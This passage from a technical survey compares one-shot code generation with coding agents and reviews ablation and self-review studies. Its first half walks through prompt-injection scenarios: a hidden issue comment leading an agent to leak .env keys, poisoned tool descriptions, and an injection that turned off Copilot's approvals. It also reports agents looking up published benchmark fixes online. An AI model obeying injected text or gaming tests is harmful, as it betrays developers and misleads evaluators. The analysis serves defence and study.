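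The developer tells the agent to fix the newest issue, and the agent reads the whole report. The model may well ignore the comment and fix the bug. If it follows the comment instead, the agent opens `.env`, an ordinary action for a coding agent, and publishes the keys in a pull request, a proposed change that the stranger can read.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The table applies them to the example.

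| Condition | One-shot generator with the issue in its prompt | Agent asked to fix the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Only what the developer included | `.env`, the rest of the project, and often other files on the computer |
| Untrusted content | The issue | The issue, its comments, other people's packages, web pages |
| A way out | None until someone runs the code, if the reply is plain text | The pull request, a comment, or any network request |

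Even a one-shot generator can leak data if its chat window loads images or displays links, because a web address can carry stolen data. Willison also points to an attack on GitHub's connector for language models, where a single tool could read public issues, access private projects and create pull requests.

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, at least during the run. If the agent has no network access and cannot publish anything, the keys stay on the computer. But the stranger could instead use the hidden comment to tell the agent to remove the path check from `get_upload`, which requires only untrusted content and permission to edit files. The stranger could also have the agent add a line to the website's code that sends the keys out later, using the website's network access instead of the agent's. Willison's conditions work well as a test for data theft, but an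 agent that lacks one of them can still do damage.

### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older name, "confused deputy", for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, where it stored usage statistics. Users could choose a file for their debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

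Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. He proposes capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file and could not supply one for the billing file.

The unsafe `get_upload` is a confused deputy because it uses the website's rights to open whatever path a visitor names. A few lines of code can fix this by checking whether the path is inside the folder. The agent in the example makes a similar mistake when it reads `.env` with the developer's rights at a stranger's request. No short check can fix that, because the request is in ordinary English and the tool call to open `.env` doesn't show whether it originated with the developer or the stranger.

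David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises assuming that an attacker could do as much harm through the agent as they could with direct access to its tools. He also quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should keep only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an agent reading the stranger's issue could write a public comment but could not open `.env`.

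Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the agent from editing the code, because a stranger cannot do that either. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk relate confused-deputy attacks to integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input must not influence trusted results. But a developer who asks an agent to fix an issue wants the issue to influence the code. The stranger's report can contain both a useful specification and an attack.

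### What each property adds

An attacker can redirect an agent's plan. If the hidden comment leads the model to add "collect the deployment settings" to its plan, a harness like the one Fan and colleagues built will attach that line to every later call, where it looks like the model's own plan rather than a stranger's request. Writing the plan before the agent reads any outside text can help, because the developer or the harness can then compare later actions with it.

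Tools let a model's output have effects outside the conversation. An injected sentence that might produce a bad paragraph in a chat window can cause a network request when the model has a shell. Restricting the tools limits the damage only if the restrictions protect the right things. A rule that confines edits to the project folder doesn't protect the path check in `uploads.py`. Tools also add text to the model's input, because the harness gives the model a description of each one. Maloyan and Namiot describe poisoned tools whose descriptions contain hidden instructions, such as to read a credentials file before every call.

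If an agent has memory, one bad input can keep affecting it. The stranger's comment stays in the history and reaches the model again at each later step, unless the harness removes it. A summary might preserve the instruction but drop the fact that a stranger wrote it. The agent might also copy the instruction into `AGENTS.md`, and later sessions would then load it as part of the project's own guidance. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described attacks of this kind, which copy themselves into a model's long-term memory.

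The feedback that makes agents useful also brings in untrusted text. The failed test in the earlier run led the agent to the right error class, but test output can also include messages from packages that strangers wrote. A line saying "run this command to repair your installation" looks much like a real error message, and the agent is built to respond to error messages. If the harness blocked all such output, the agent would lose the information it needs to correct its mistakes. Self-review adds no outside text, but a reviewing model that reads the same history also reads the injected instruction.

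A person can inspect one-shot code before using it, whereas an agent may already have read `.env` and opened the pull request by the time the developer looks. Developers can require approval for each action, but the trend is towards fewer approvals. In 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which Claude Code does not ask the user about every action, the default on three of its plans, according to Willison's page *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. Reading the log afterwards is a weak substitute for approving actions beforehand. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider agents' logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, and warn that a compromised agent can leave the attack out of its final answer.

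These threats can also combine. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in August 2025, that let an injected instruction make the agent use a tool to change its own settings. Every tool call then ran without approval, including in later sessions, because the settings file preserved the change.

### How exposure adds up

Even a small chance of success matters if an agent reads a lot of outside text. If each untrusted document has a probability p of taking over the agent, and the documents are independent, the chance that at least one of n documents succeeds is

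1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.5% and n = 200, this gives 1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63, or 63%. The chance first exceeds 50% at the 139th document. For a developer who pastes a single issue into a one-shot prompt, the same formula gives 0.5%.

The 0.5% matches the lowest success rate in a contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, in which people attacked 13 models. But that rate is per attempt, and the contestants knew the conversation and the exact action they had to cause. Most issues and web pages contain no attack. If one document in 100 contained an attack with a 0.5% chance of success, the risk over 200 documents would be about 1%. The 63% is the risk for an agent that reads 200 hostile documents, which is more plausible for a targeted public project than for a private one.

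The total risk could also be lower or higher than the independence assumption implies. It stays at 0.5% if all 200 documents succeed or fail together, and reaches 200 × 0.5% = 100% if no two ever succeed together.

Some evidence suggests that failures cluster, which would make 63% too high. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the contest's most resistant model, succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Suppose that 13 in 37 agent setups are vulnerable and the rest are completely safe. For the average to stay at 0.5%, the success rate per document must be about 1.4% in the vulnerable setups. The risk over 200 documents is then about 94% for a vulnerable setup and zero for the others, or 33% on average. That average shouldn't reassure a developer who doesn't know which kind of setup they have, because their own risk could be 94%.

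Attackers can also make the risk higher than the formula suggests, because they learn from failure and reuse what works. In the contest, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who tests the text beforehand may therefore have a chance closer to 50% than 0.5%. At 50% each, two documents would have a 75% chance of at least one success if they were independent. Two texts that are each harmless alone can also succeed as a pair. Greshake and colleagues describe a short injection that gets the model to fetch a longer one.

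### The developer who pastes code unread

This comparison is arguably unfair to agents, because a developer who copies one-shot code into a terminal without reading it also runs untrusted output with their own access rights. Spracklen and colleagues' attack depends on this behaviour, and there is some evidence that it happens. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had invented, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. This shows that a package with an invented name can attract downloads, but not how many came from people following a model's advice.

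The objection is right about what happens when the code runs, and an agent can even be safer in that respect. If the agent works in a sandbox without passwords or keys, a malicious package has little to steal, while the same package on the developer's laptop may find them all.

One-shot generation and coding agents differ in how an attacker can get in. With one-shot generation, a stranger who files an issue can't influence the reply if the developer writes the prompt without any outside text. An attacker would have to use a less direct route, such as poisoning the training data or publishing a package under a name the model invented. An agent reads the stranger's issue as part of its normal work, and can then choose further actions based on what it finds on the computer. One-shot code is fixed before it runs, so the developer can read it first, though many don't.

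The difference shrinks when the developer pastes issues and error messages into the chat and runs each reply without reading it. The developer is then doing by hand what the harness does automatically, and the stranger's hidden comment can reach the model in the same way.

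## Experiments that switch parts of the agent on and off

An agent can look things up and correct its mistakes, so it should solve more tasks than a one-shot generator. Researchers measure how much each part of an agent contributes through ablation, which means removing one part of a working system, leaving the rest unchanged and seeing how far the score falls. Most ablations of coding agents remove the plan, the specialised tools or the handling of long histories, and very few remove the loop.

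### What a fair comparison requires

Both versions need the same model, tasks and budget. Comparing a one-shot generator with an agent usually changes several things at once, so researchers can test versions in between. For `get_upload`, these versions might look like this.

| Version | What the model receives | Mistakes likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | The request | Invented folder, wrong error class, missing path check |
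| One reply with the right files | The request, `config.py`, `uploads.py`, `errors.py` and the tests | Missing path check |
| Several replies with test results | The same files, and the test output after each attempt | Missing path check |
| Full agent | The request, and whatever the model chooses to read or run | Missing path check |

The difference between the first two versions measures how much better context helps. The third version adds feedback, and only the fourth shows what the model gains from choosing its own steps.

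The effect of a larger budget can also be mistaken for a benefit of the loop. Suppose a one-shot generator solves 30% of tasks, and an agent with the same model solves 60% at eight times the cost. Three independent one-shot replies have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of including a correct one, at three-eighths of the agent's cost. If a test can identify the correct reply, retrying solves more tasks than the agent does.

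That calculation assumes that the model has a 30% chance of solving each task. If it always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the others, retries gain nothing. Researchers therefore have to measure the gain by running the retries, with access to the same tests as the agent.

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction in an agent's prompt so that the agent would stop and report when it got stuck, after which a script resumed the run. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, average scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points, but the agent also used more tokens. Rodionov could not tell how much of the gain came from a better procedure and how much from extra computation.

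An agent loop can make results worse when the step budget is tight. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports one of the few direct tests of the loop. Models wrote missing methods for Django, a Python web framework, with and without the SWE-agent harness. They did better without the harness when the agent was limited to ten steps. The agent received the path to the file but not its contents, so it had to spend steps reading. Results with a 75-step limit suggested that the ten-step agent failed mainly because it ran out of steps.

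Tools can also give an agent the answer. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), agents with web access could look up the published fix for the bug they were working on. DeepSeek and Qwen models did so in 312 of 439 runs, and 96% of those runs passed, compared with 71% of the runs that never used the network. Claude models did so in 4 of 445 runs. Liu and Han discarded these results and cut off the agents' web access.

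Even a fair comparison can mislead if it uses too few tasks. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores of ten identical runs of an agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. They calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

### From SWE-bench to simple retries

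Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-bench in 2023. It contains 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects, and a model's change must pass hidden tests to count as a fix. In the original experiments, a search program retrieved files and the model wrote its change in one reply. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the issues this way.

In 2024, many of the same researchers released SWE-agent, which gave the model an interface with commands for searching, viewing and editing files. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 1.3% when the same model was given retrieved files and replied once. This is strong evidence that the added parts helped the models of that time, although an agent run cost about twelve times as much as a single reply.

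Agentless, released later that year, used a fixed workflow instead of letting the model choose its own steps. It solved 32% of a 300-issue subset, more than any open-source agent had by then, at an average cost of 70 cents per issue. A good part of agents' improvement over a single reply therefore did not require giving the model that choice.

*AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), compared the accuracy and cost of published agents with those of simple strategies, such as a script that asked the model again when its answer failed the example tests. On the 164 small problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, the simple strategies matched the accuracy of the more elaborate agents, some of which cost many times more. The result applies to short functions with ready-made tests, where the loop helps least.

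Scores have since risen so far that flaws in the benchmark have become a problem. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and a report by The Decoder, at least 59.4% of the audited issues had tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

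That makes at least 82 faulty issues. Yet in one of Liu and Han's configurations, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 458 of 492 issues. Even if every issue it failed or did not attempt was faulty, the model must have passed about 40 faulty ones. The tests may accept only some of the correct solutions, and the model may have guessed the accepted one or remembered it from training.

Faulty tests distort ablations less than they distort model rankings, because both versions of the agent run on the same tests. But an issue reveals nothing about the part that researchers removed if neither version can pass its tests or if the model can solve it from memory.

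### Planning, tools and memory in one harness

The most detailed ablation so far is the September 2026 study by Fan and colleagues. They kept their harness's loop fixed and varied the plan, the tools and the handling of long histories. They tested four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion parameters, and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks.

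The experiments cover 22 settings for each of four models on each of two benchmarks, or 176 combinations in all. Twenty of the settings come from combining five ways of handling the history with four window sizes. The other two remove the stored plan or replace the typed tools with a bare shell. The table gives success rates in percent for these two changes, both made with a window of 128,000 tokens. The full version has the plan, the typed tools and all three methods of shortening the history.

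| Model | SWE-bench Verified: full | No plan | Shell only | Terminal-Bench: full | No plan | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 39.3 | 43.8 |

The plan clearly improved success only for the smallest model, which it kept working long enough to attempt a fix. Without the plan, 68.6% of that model's SWE-bench runs ended before it had edited anything, compared with 27.8% with the plan, and the median run lasted 5 turns instead of 40. The plan also raised the cost per task from 2 cents to 9, and the study did not test whether the model would have done as well if that money had gone to about four attempts without a plan.

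For the two strongest models, the plan mainly cut costs, by about 30% per SWE-bench task. The small drops in success could be due to chance. Most of the saving came from skipping checks that the models would otherwise have run after editing. Fan and colleagues call these checks redundant, which is fair if the goal is to pass SWE-bench's tests, but they did not measure whether any of them would have revealed a security flaw.

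The results for tools are more mixed. With only a shell, the 550-billion-parameter model solved more SWE-bench tasks at less than half the cost ($1.11 instead of $2.33), because it combined several operations into one command. The smallest model kept calling tools that had been removed, which ended 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench.

A high score with the full harness does not guarantee skill with a shell. Mistral's model had the best SWE-bench score of the four but lost 23.2 points without the typed tools, and about a third of its shell-only runs ended without an edit. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the work already happens in a shell, it did slightly better without the typed tools. Removing them also removed the automatic checks after each edit and the rule that the model must read a file before changing it, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

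Memory had the largest effect, but only when the context window was small. Without a method for shortening the history, a run failed once its history outgrew the window. On SWE-bench, this happened in an average of 78.7% of runs with a 32,000-token window and 8.7% with a 128,000-token window. It never happened with any of the shortening methods. The table shows how many percentage points these methods added to the success rate, averaged over the four models.

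| Window, in tokens | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

With the smallest context window, Mistral's model went from 12.6% to 63.8% on SWE-bench when the harness first replaced old results with placeholders and then summarised the history. With the largest window, the same method raised its score only from 67.4% to 68.6%. With a shortened history, the models behaved much the same at each stage of the work but got further before the run ended. The choice of shortening method made little difference to success. Letting the model recall deleted results brought no gain over deleting them permanently, and in 36 of the 64 settings that offered recall, the models never used it.

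In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) found a similar pattern with another harness. One version of the harness kept the full history and stopped when the context window was full. The other shortened old tool results, warned the model when it repeated itself, and corrected a few predictable command errors. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the first version solved 43 of 169 tasks and the second solved 72. With 262,144 tokens, the two versions performed about the same.

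Lewis gave both versions 480 seconds per task, but the first version often filled its context window and stopped before the time ran out. Much of the benefit of memory management may therefore come from letting the agent use more of its allotted time. The gain in solved tasks was also no longer statistically significant when Lewis grouped tasks from the same project together.

### Different tools for the same actions

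Adding a tool can change both what actions an agent can take and how it requests those actions. In August 2026, Xu, Saghir and colleagues tried to isolate the second effect in *The Devil Is in the Interface* by comparing six interfaces that gave the model roughly the same abilities. The baseline was a bare shell. Four others added simple commands for searching and editing, a search tool that accepts ordinary English, a tool for recording hypotheses, or a scratchpad for notes. The sixth replaced the shell with Python code.

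Qwen3-Coder 30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted 65 real issues ten times with every interface, for a total of 11,700 runs. Overall success rates were similar across interfaces, but the interface affected how reliably a model repeated its successes, how widely it searched and how much it cost.

To measure reliability, Xu and colleagues used pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. With n attempts and c successes,

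pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

The pass^k metric is much stricter than pass@k, which requires only one success. In the earlier example, three of five versions of `get_upload` passed the functional tests, which gives a pass@2 of 0.9 but a pass^2 of only 3/10 = 0.3.

The simple commands improved reliability for all three models. For Qwen3-Coder, the weakest, pass^9 rose from 0.020 to 0.094, and the benefit held when Xu and colleagues raised the number of attempts per issue to 30. A likely reason is that it made fewer clumsy mistakes. Edits that broke the program fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per run, and malformed commands almost disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made few such mistakes to begin with, and its pass^9 rose only from 0.252 to 0.283.

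The English search tool led models to read a wider range of files and find over 11% more of the relevant ones, but their final changes were hardly more varied. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports the same pattern in a review of 164 scholarly works, where improving one part of an agent often fails to improve the final result. Having agents write Python instead of separate commands cut steps by 41.6% and token use by 56.3% with similar success, but it made Qwen3-Coder less reliable.

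The scratchpad and the hypothesis tool had little effect. Models mostly used them to write down reasoning they would have produced anyway, and neither tool gave them new information.

These results seem to conflict with the large losses that Fan and colleagues found when they removed typed tools. One reason may be that Xu and colleagues started with the shell and mostly added to it, while Fan and colleagues took tools away from a model that kept trying to use them. The models also differed, and a model can be good at fixing code but bad at working through a shell.

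### Swapping the whole harness

Other studies keep the model and replace the entire harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was clearly not due to chance. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

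Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest issues they used, switching the harness changed the result for a median of 13% of issues. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. No harness was best on average, although for one model the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

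Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, depended very little on its harness. It solved 36 or 37 of the 45 issues in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, stayed within one issue of its usual score when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, and also when they removed the shell instead. With only 45 issues, these tests could have missed a moderate loss.

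The harness did affect some models' scores. On a larger set of issues, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest issues, but its scores in the two harnesses differed by less than 2 points on the larger set.

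Poor connections between an agent's parts can also make its model look weak. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) attributes much of the gap between published agent scores and the scores other researchers get when they try to reproduce them to friction in the harness, such as unclear edits or distorted tool output. Liu and Han cite an extreme case in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

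All of these harnesses have a loop, so the small differences between them do not show how much the loop adds. Even mini-SWE-agent lets the model read files, run tests and try again. The results suggest that strong models with large context windows need little beyond that.

### Models trained inside a harness

The component studies did not use the strongest models available. Planning clearly improved success only for the weakest model that Fan and colleagues tested, so its benefit may shrink as models improve. Liu and Han's results with Claude Opus 5.5 fit this view, but they concern whole harnesses rather than planning alone. The need for typed tools is harder to predict from a model's score, since Mistral's model scored highest on SWE-bench Verified with the full harness but also lost the most without typed tools. None of these experiments included security tests.

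A deeper problem is that many models now learn to code inside a harness. Thangarajah and colleagues tested models that other teams had fine-tuned (trained further) on recorded agent runs. One solved 49.7% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, the harness it had trained with, but only 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Another fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode, mainly because OpenCode could not read the format of its tool calls.

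Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the variation to fine-tuning, since the models varied less before it. But the original models' scores also depended on the agent. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 29.0% in OpenHands and 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent.

Training can also hide the value of a part that researchers later remove. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that trains a model while adapting its harness. During training, a second model supplied written advice on how to repair particular kinds of bug. The gains from this advice remained after the researchers removed it, so anyone who ran an ablation only on the finished agent would wrongly conclude that the advice had never mattered. By contrast, removing the tools and automatic checks that had developed alongside the model lowered performance by up to 7.7 points.

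Not every model depends so heavily on one harness. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek claims that its model's abilities carry over well between harnesses. Liu and Han's independent tests of the model partly support this. On their larger set of issues, its results in the three harnesses were within about 3 points of each other, but on the hardest issues the gap reached 14 points.

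Restricting a model that learned to search, run tests and revise to a single reply without tools removes its feedback and also puts it in conditions it was not trained for, so the fall in its score reflects both changes. Researchers could instead compare an agent with a model trained to answer in one reply, giving each the same budget. That would help a developer choose between the two systems, but it would not isolate the effect of the loop, because the models would also differ.

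## Experiments on self-review and repeated revision

An agent can write a `get_upload` that passes every test and still leaks files, so many systems have the model review and rewrite the finished code. In experiments, the results depend greatly on whether the model relies on its own opinion or on external feedback.

A model that reviews the version of `get_upload` without the path check may recognise the flaw. It may also approve the function because nothing in the request suggested a hostile user, which is the same reason it left out the check. A scanner that reports CWE-22 on the line with `open` gives the model information it did not have. The names of the methods don't reliably show which kind of review they use. Several that researchers call "self-correction" or "reflection" give the model test results, a scanner's findings or even the right answer between rounds.

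### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Self-Refine relies on opinion alone. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model M for the first draft, the feedback and the revision. If x is the task and y_t the draft after t rounds, then

fb_t = M(feedback prompt, x, y_t)

y_(t+1) = M(revision prompt, x, y_0, fb_0, …, y_t, fb_t).

The process stops after four rounds, or earlier if the feedback calls for no more changes. Across seven tasks and three models, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains were very uneven. GPT-4's score for readable code, which measured how many variables had suitable names, rose from 27.4% to 56.2%. The share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its score in school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

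A model can spot a badly named variable more easily than a wrong step in a calculation, which often looks fine. In mathematics, ChatGPT's feedback on its own answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain from revision rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong.

Some of the improvement came from rewriting rather than from the criticism. On the task of speeding up programs, ChatGPT scored 23.9% at first, 24.8% after revising without feedback, 26.0% after revising with a general instruction to be more efficient, and 27.5% after revising with specific criticism. None of the seven tasks tested security.

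*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory of past failures. One model attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model call writes a short note on what went wrong. The next attempt receives up to three of these notes. On HumanEval, the 164 problems written to test Codex, Reflexion reached a pass@1 of 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 on its own.

For programming tasks, the evaluator runs unit tests that the model wrote itself. This feedback is only partly external, because Python checks whether each test passes but the model chooses what to test and what result to expect. If the model didn't account for a file name like `../../etc/passwd` when it wrote `get_upload`, it may not test for one either.

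### When models spoil right answers

For question answering, Reflexion used a stronger signal. Its evaluator compared each answer with the correct one and indicated whether it was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much of the reported gain from self-correction depended on access to the correct answers. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the researchers used the correct answer to decide when to stop. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

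| Model and task | First answer | After two unaided rounds | With the correct answer deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, questions that combine several facts | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

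GPT-4 answered 200 mathematics questions and got 9 wrong. After it reviewed its answers without help, 22 were wrong. When the review stopped as soon as an answer matched the correct one, 5 were wrong. The stopping rule doesn't show the model how to solve a problem, but it prevents the model from changing an answer that is already right.

Huang and colleagues also found two problems with earlier comparisons. The first was that they didn't account for how many responses each method used. When three copies of a ChatGPT model debated their answers for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, they scored 83.0% on school mathematics. A majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

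The other problem was the wording of the first prompt. In one of Self-Refine's tasks, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback prompt made clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, a single reply covered 81.8% of the words, and Self-Refine's feedback then lowered coverage to 75.1%. The same mistake is easy to make with code. If only the review prompt mentions path traversal, a better `get_upload` after review may show the value of mentioning path traversal rather than of review.

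Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, But Can Correct Them*, found that models did badly at self-correction because they failed to find their logical mistakes. The models did much better at correcting a mistake when given its location. In code, a compiler, a test or a scanner can find some of the mistakes. Huang and colleagues recommend running the code wherever tests specify what it should do.

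### The arithmetic of review

If 30% of programs contain a flaw and a reviewer misses 40% of the flaws, then 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of programs stay flawed after the model fixes everything the reviewer finds. If the author and the reviewer are the same model, with the same blind spots, and the reviewer therefore misses 80%, then 24% stay flawed, and the review has fixed only a fifth of the flawed programs. The 40% and 80% are illustrative, as none of these experiments measured a miss rate directly.

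Revision can also introduce flaws. Let f be the share of programs that are flawed before the review, m the share of those that remain flawed afterwards, and b the chance that the revision damages a sound program. The share of flawed programs after one round is

f × m + (1 − f) × b.

With b = 5%, the two results rise from 12% to 15.5% and from 24% to 27.5%. Review does more harm than good when b exceeds f(1 − m)/(1 − f). This limit is about 26% in the first case, well above 5%, but only 8.6% with shared blind spots.

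The limit is even lower for a model that makes few mistakes. GPT-4's first answers in mathematics were wrong 4.5% of the time. A review that corrected 60% of those mistakes would still have lowered the model's score if it had also made more than 2.8% of the right answers wrong.

If m and b stay the same from round to round, the share of flawed programs moves towards

b / (1 − m + b),

whatever the starting point. With m = 80% and b = 5%, this is 20%. A collection in which 30% of programs are flawed improves to 20.6% after ten rounds. A collection with no flaws at all deteriorates to 18.9%. The same reviewer with the same habits can thus look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another.

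Real revision is less regular. The easiest flaws disappear first, so m probably rises in later rounds. The value of b depends on how much the model is told to change.

### A second model and a stronger model

Using a different model as the reviewer can reduce shared blind spots. Miller (2026), in *Review Beats Planning*, had Qwen2.5-Coder-14B write functions and the larger Qwen3-32B review them against the task description. If the reviewer reported a bug, the first model got one chance to fix it. In the basic version, nobody ran the code before the final tests.

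On HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems with many more tests, review raised pass@1 from 78.0% to 87.8%. Having the larger model write a plan beforehand lowered pass@1 to 75.6%, often because the smaller model used a library function the plan suggested without importing it. Adding up to three retries with the examples in the task description raised the score with review to 90.2%.

The result shows that one model's review can improve another's code, which Huang and colleagues didn't test. It doesn't show how much the reviewing itself contributed. The larger model scored 84.1% when it wrote the functions alone, but Miller had turned its reasoning mode off for that test and on for the reviews. The natural comparison would have been to let it write the code with reasoning on.

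The gain also depended on the benchmark. On MBPP+, whose 378 problems mostly have a one-line description and a single example, the same pipeline raised pass@1 only from 67.5% to 69.8%. The net reduction in failures was about 44% on HumanEval+ and 7% on MBPP+. Miller attributes the difference to the fuller descriptions in HumanEval+, which give a reviewer something to check the code against. Having the larger model add examples and edge cases to the short descriptions did not improve the MBPP+ result further. Similarly, a request for `get_upload` that never mentions hostile file names gives a reviewer little to check the code against.

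An instruction to reflect may not improve the results of a strong model in a modern harness. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, September 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on 110 fluid simulation tasks. The agent had to set up each simulation, run it and come close to a reference result. It succeeded on 106 tasks. When the prompt also required it to reflect on its files and script before running the simulation, it again succeeded on 106.

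Running the simulation and reading the output mattered far more. The agent solved 79 tasks when it could run the simulation tools at most twice per task, and 106 when it could run them up to ten times. Some of that increase came from tasks that need more than two tools, rather than from repairs.

Shi and Zhang suggest that the model already reviews its own work without being told to. That is plausible, but the experiment only compared totals, and only four failures were left for reflection to fix. The extra instruction did not lower the overall score, unlike the review prompts of 2023. Neither Miller nor Shi and Zhang tested security.

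### Revision with a scanner's report

In one of the larger experiments on security, *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) tested five open models with 8 to 34 billion parameters on 1,404 programming requests in eight languages, covering 50 types of weakness. A scanner called the Insecure Code Detector checked each program. In each of three revision rounds, the model received its earlier attempts and the scanner's findings, with the CWE number and a short hint for each finding, and revised the code.

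| Stage | Average share of programs rated secure | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 70.74% | |
| After one round | 76.74% | +6.00 |
| After two rounds | 78.40% | +1.66 |
| After three rounds | 79.43% | +1.03 |

Datta and colleagues call the method self-reflection, but the model was given the scanner's findings, so the feedback was external. Even so, most flaws remained. In the first round, the best model, from the Qwen family, repaired nearly 8% of all programs and damaged fewer than 1%. About 27% of its first drafts were insecure, so it fixed roughly three in ten of those. In the terms of the review arithmetic, m was about 70% and b was below 1.4%. The scanner's findings included the type of weakness each time, but this was evidently often not enough for the model to remove it.

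Path traversal (CWE-22) was among the hardest weaknesses. For it and three other types, between about 10% and 35% of the first drafts were secure, compared with 85% to 90% for hard-coded passwords and several other types. Datta and colleagues explain that the second group has standard fixes that a model can apply almost as a template. File paths depend more on the project.

The study ran no functional tests, so a model could have raised its security score by removing the feature that caused the warning. The study also counted any reply that was not complete code as insecure. This prevented empty answers from counting as secure, but part of the improvement could have come from models finishing programs they had left incomplete.

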